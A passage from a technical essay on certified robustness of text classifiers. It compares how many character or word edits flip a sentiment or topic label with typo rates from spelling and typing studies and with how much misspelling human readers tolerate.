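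*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar figure, 13.6%, for the 488 reviews that experts edited for Gardner and colleagues. The paper's formula counts characters, but the paper also describes the measure as counting word edits. For an average review, 13.6% is about 180 character edits or about 32 word edits, depending on which unit was used.

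The nearest text with the opposite label may be much closer than these averages, because the editors wanted a natural review, not the shortest possible change. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared the places they changed. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16% for the longest ones, so there are often several ways to reverse the label of a long review.

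Very small edits can also fail to reverse a text's sentiment. Automatic methods that change as little as possible have produced phrases such as "racism was best", which do not clearly express the opposite sentiment (*NeuroCounterfactuals*, 2022). People therefore need to check whether an edit has changed the label. Gardner and colleagues did this with at least 100 film reviews, which members of their team who had not done the editing read in both original and edited form. They identified the sentiment correctly in 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited versions.

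BERT did worse on the same kind of test. Its accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the revised reviews, and it got both versions right in only 77.8% of the pairs. The limit on the two radii applies only to those pairs. In the others, a certificate for one version could reach the other, because BERT gives both the same label.

### Why topics allow more edits than sentiment

A negation reverses an opinion but does not change the topic. "Arsenal did not win the cup" is as much about sport as "Arsenal won the cup". Most of the names and nouns in a news item indicate its topic, so an editor would have to replace many of them to change its class. In a film review, by contrast, much of the text describes the plot and the cast, and a few sentences may express the whole opinion.

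Experiments with classifiers support the same conclusion. Ross and colleagues built a program that rewrites parts of a text until a classifier changes its answer. The word edits averaged 17.3% of the text for film reviews and 26.1% for newsgroup posts sorted into six topics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the decisive words and change as few of them as possible. This changed a classifier's answer on 97% of film reviews, with an average distance of 14.2%, and in 82% of cases on AG-News, with an average distance of 23.2%.

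However, both experiments looked for edits that change the classifier's answer, so they do not show when the correct label changes. Neither program is guaranteed to find the shortest such edit.

The advantage of topics is also relative to length. If these distances count words, 23.2% of a 38-word news item is about 9 words, while 14.2% of an average film review is about 33. The topic of a short headline can be as easy to change as an opinion. One edit turns "Sharks rally late in New York", which is about ice hockey, into "Shares rally late in New York", which is about business.

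### How many errors people leave in a text

Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964) describes a spelling corrector that assumes each word has at most one error: a wrong, missing or extra letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped. The assumption fits most misspellings. Kukich's survey *Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (1992) reports that about 80% of the misspelt words Damerau studied had a single error of this kind. The share was 94% in Pollock and Zamora's study of 50,000 misspellings in scientific databases, and 69% in Mitton's study of handwritten school essays.

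These shares overstate how many misspellings are one edit from the right word, because swapping two letters counts as two edits here. They also describe single words, whereas a budget of k = 1 covers only one such error in the whole text. The number of misspelt words therefore matters more than the number of errors in each word.

That number depends heavily on who wrote the text and how. The table applies the rates in Kukich's survey to a 38-word news item and a 233-word film review.

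| Source | Misspelt words | Expected in a news item | Expected in a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency copy | 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Scientific databases | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten school essays | 2.5% | 1 | 6 |
| Typed telephone conversations | 6% | 2 | 14 |

A budget of one or two edits would cover nearly every item of news agency copy, since only about one in 50 would contain a misspelt word. Two edits would often be too few for typed conversation. All the rates are more than thirty years old, and spelling checkers have probably lowered some of them. The rates for news copy, databases and conversations also leave out errors that produce another real word, which made up 40% of the misspellings in the school essays.

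More recent data come from typing tests. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, analysed an online test in which 168,960 people each copied 15 English sentences. The participants memorised each sentence, then typed it as quickly and accurately as they could. They could correct mistakes, and about 6% of their keypresses were Backspace or Delete.

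The researchers calculated the edit distance between each original sentence and the final version, then divided it by the length of the longer one. The average was 1.17%, and 90% of participants were below 2.66%. On phones, the average in the same kind of test is about twice as high, at 2.34%. If these rates applied to other texts, we would expect the following numbers of edits:

| Text | Characters | Keyboard, average | Phone, average | Keyboard, 90th percentile |
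|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| News item | 240 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Film review | 1,300 | 15 | 30 | 35 |

If errors occurred independently at the average keyboard rate, 88% of headlines would contain at most one edit and 98% at most two. For news items, the shares would be 23% and 47%. About one review in 30,000 would contain at most two edits.

Some people type much more carefully than others, so errors cluster, and there would be more clean reviews and more very messy ones than this calculation suggests. The participants had also chosen to take a typing test, and 72% had taken a typing course. Someone copying a sentence against the clock may leave more errors than someone who rereads a review before posting it, and some of the differences may come from misremembering the sentence. The test therefore gives a rough estimate of the errors in quickly typed text,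 but not a rate for published reviews or emails.

A missing or extra space can count as two word edits, so these errors matter for certificates that count words. In one collection of typed conversations that Kukich studied, 15% of the misspellings that were not real words came from running words together or splitting them.

### Ordinary typos are not attacks

A robustness certificate covers even the most damaging edits within the budget, but people who mistype a word don't choose their edits to fool the classifier. Suppose that 10 of the 5,300 strings within one edit of a 100-character text change the classifier's answer. The classifier is not robust on this text at k = 1, although a typo drawn at random from the 5,300 strings would change its answer only about once in 500 times.

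For accidental typos, average accuracy on mistyped texts is usually the more useful measure. We can estimate it without a certificate by running the classifier on a sample of such texts. The sample should contain real typing errors, because some errors are much more common than others. In one study of typists described in Kukich's survey, 58% of wrong letters came from a neighbouring key. Most studies in the survey also found few errors in the first letter of a word.

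A classifier's average accuracy can be high even on reviews with 15 typos, far more edits than most methods can certify. But high average accuracy gives no protection against a spammer, who can try thousands of versions and send the one that works. An adversary can make as many changes as the reader will tolerate, so we can't use typing rates to decide how many edits to allow an adversary.

### What readers can still understand

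Readers cope with far more errors than typists normally leave. In *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, Hahn, Keller and colleagues (2019) recorded the eye movements of 16 native English speakers as they read 20 newspaper texts averaging 323 words. Either 10% or 50% of the words contained a real misspelling or a swap of two neighbouring letters. After each text, participants answered a question with four choices.

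The readers got 72% of the questions right, compared with 70% in an earlier experiment where other readers saw the same texts without errors. Reading times were similar in the two experiments. But within the experiment with errors, the first look at a misspelt word lasted 265 milliseconds on average, against 243 for a correct word, and texts with many errors slowed reading even on the correct words.

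An average text in this experiment with errors in half its words is at least 160 edits from the original, or about 320 if all the errors are swaps. However, the 72% combines the lightly and heavily altered texts, so readers may have understood less of the heavily altered ones. The questions also asked for a name mentioned in the text, which doesn't test whether a reader would notice a missing "not".

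Readers can tolerate even more edits when letters are replaced with similar-looking characters. In an experiment in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), six people with native or near-native English restored sentences altered in this way. With 80% of the characters disturbed, they recovered at least 93% of them on average. A 100-character message could therefore differ from the original by about 80 substitutions and still be mostly readable. However, the participants knew they were restoring altered text, and someone skimming an inbox might not make the effort.

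Other tests used only a few changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) had participants compare altered texts with the originals. Each altered text had one to three changes, mostly to characters, of a kind that should preserve the meaning. On average, participants judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. In a similar test with medical texts, reported in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021), participants judged 87% understandable and unchanged in meaning, and another 3% understandable but changed in meaning. Seeing the original makes an altered text easier to understand, so readers without it might do worse.

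Researchers disagree about the level at which character errors begin to interfere with understanding. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) cites studies with conflicting views and therefore tests classifiers at several error levels. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) found that even people sometimes had difficulty when letters were swapped in every word, so it limited the swaps to important words, 7.1% of the total.

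A guarantee for 80 or 160 edits has to restrict the kind of edit, for example to replacing letters with characters that look like them. Readers cope with that many edits because the altered words still resemble the originals, but 80 arbitrary edits also allow an adversary to insert "not " or replace most of a short message with another. If the original and edited messages have different correct labels, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust to all such changes.
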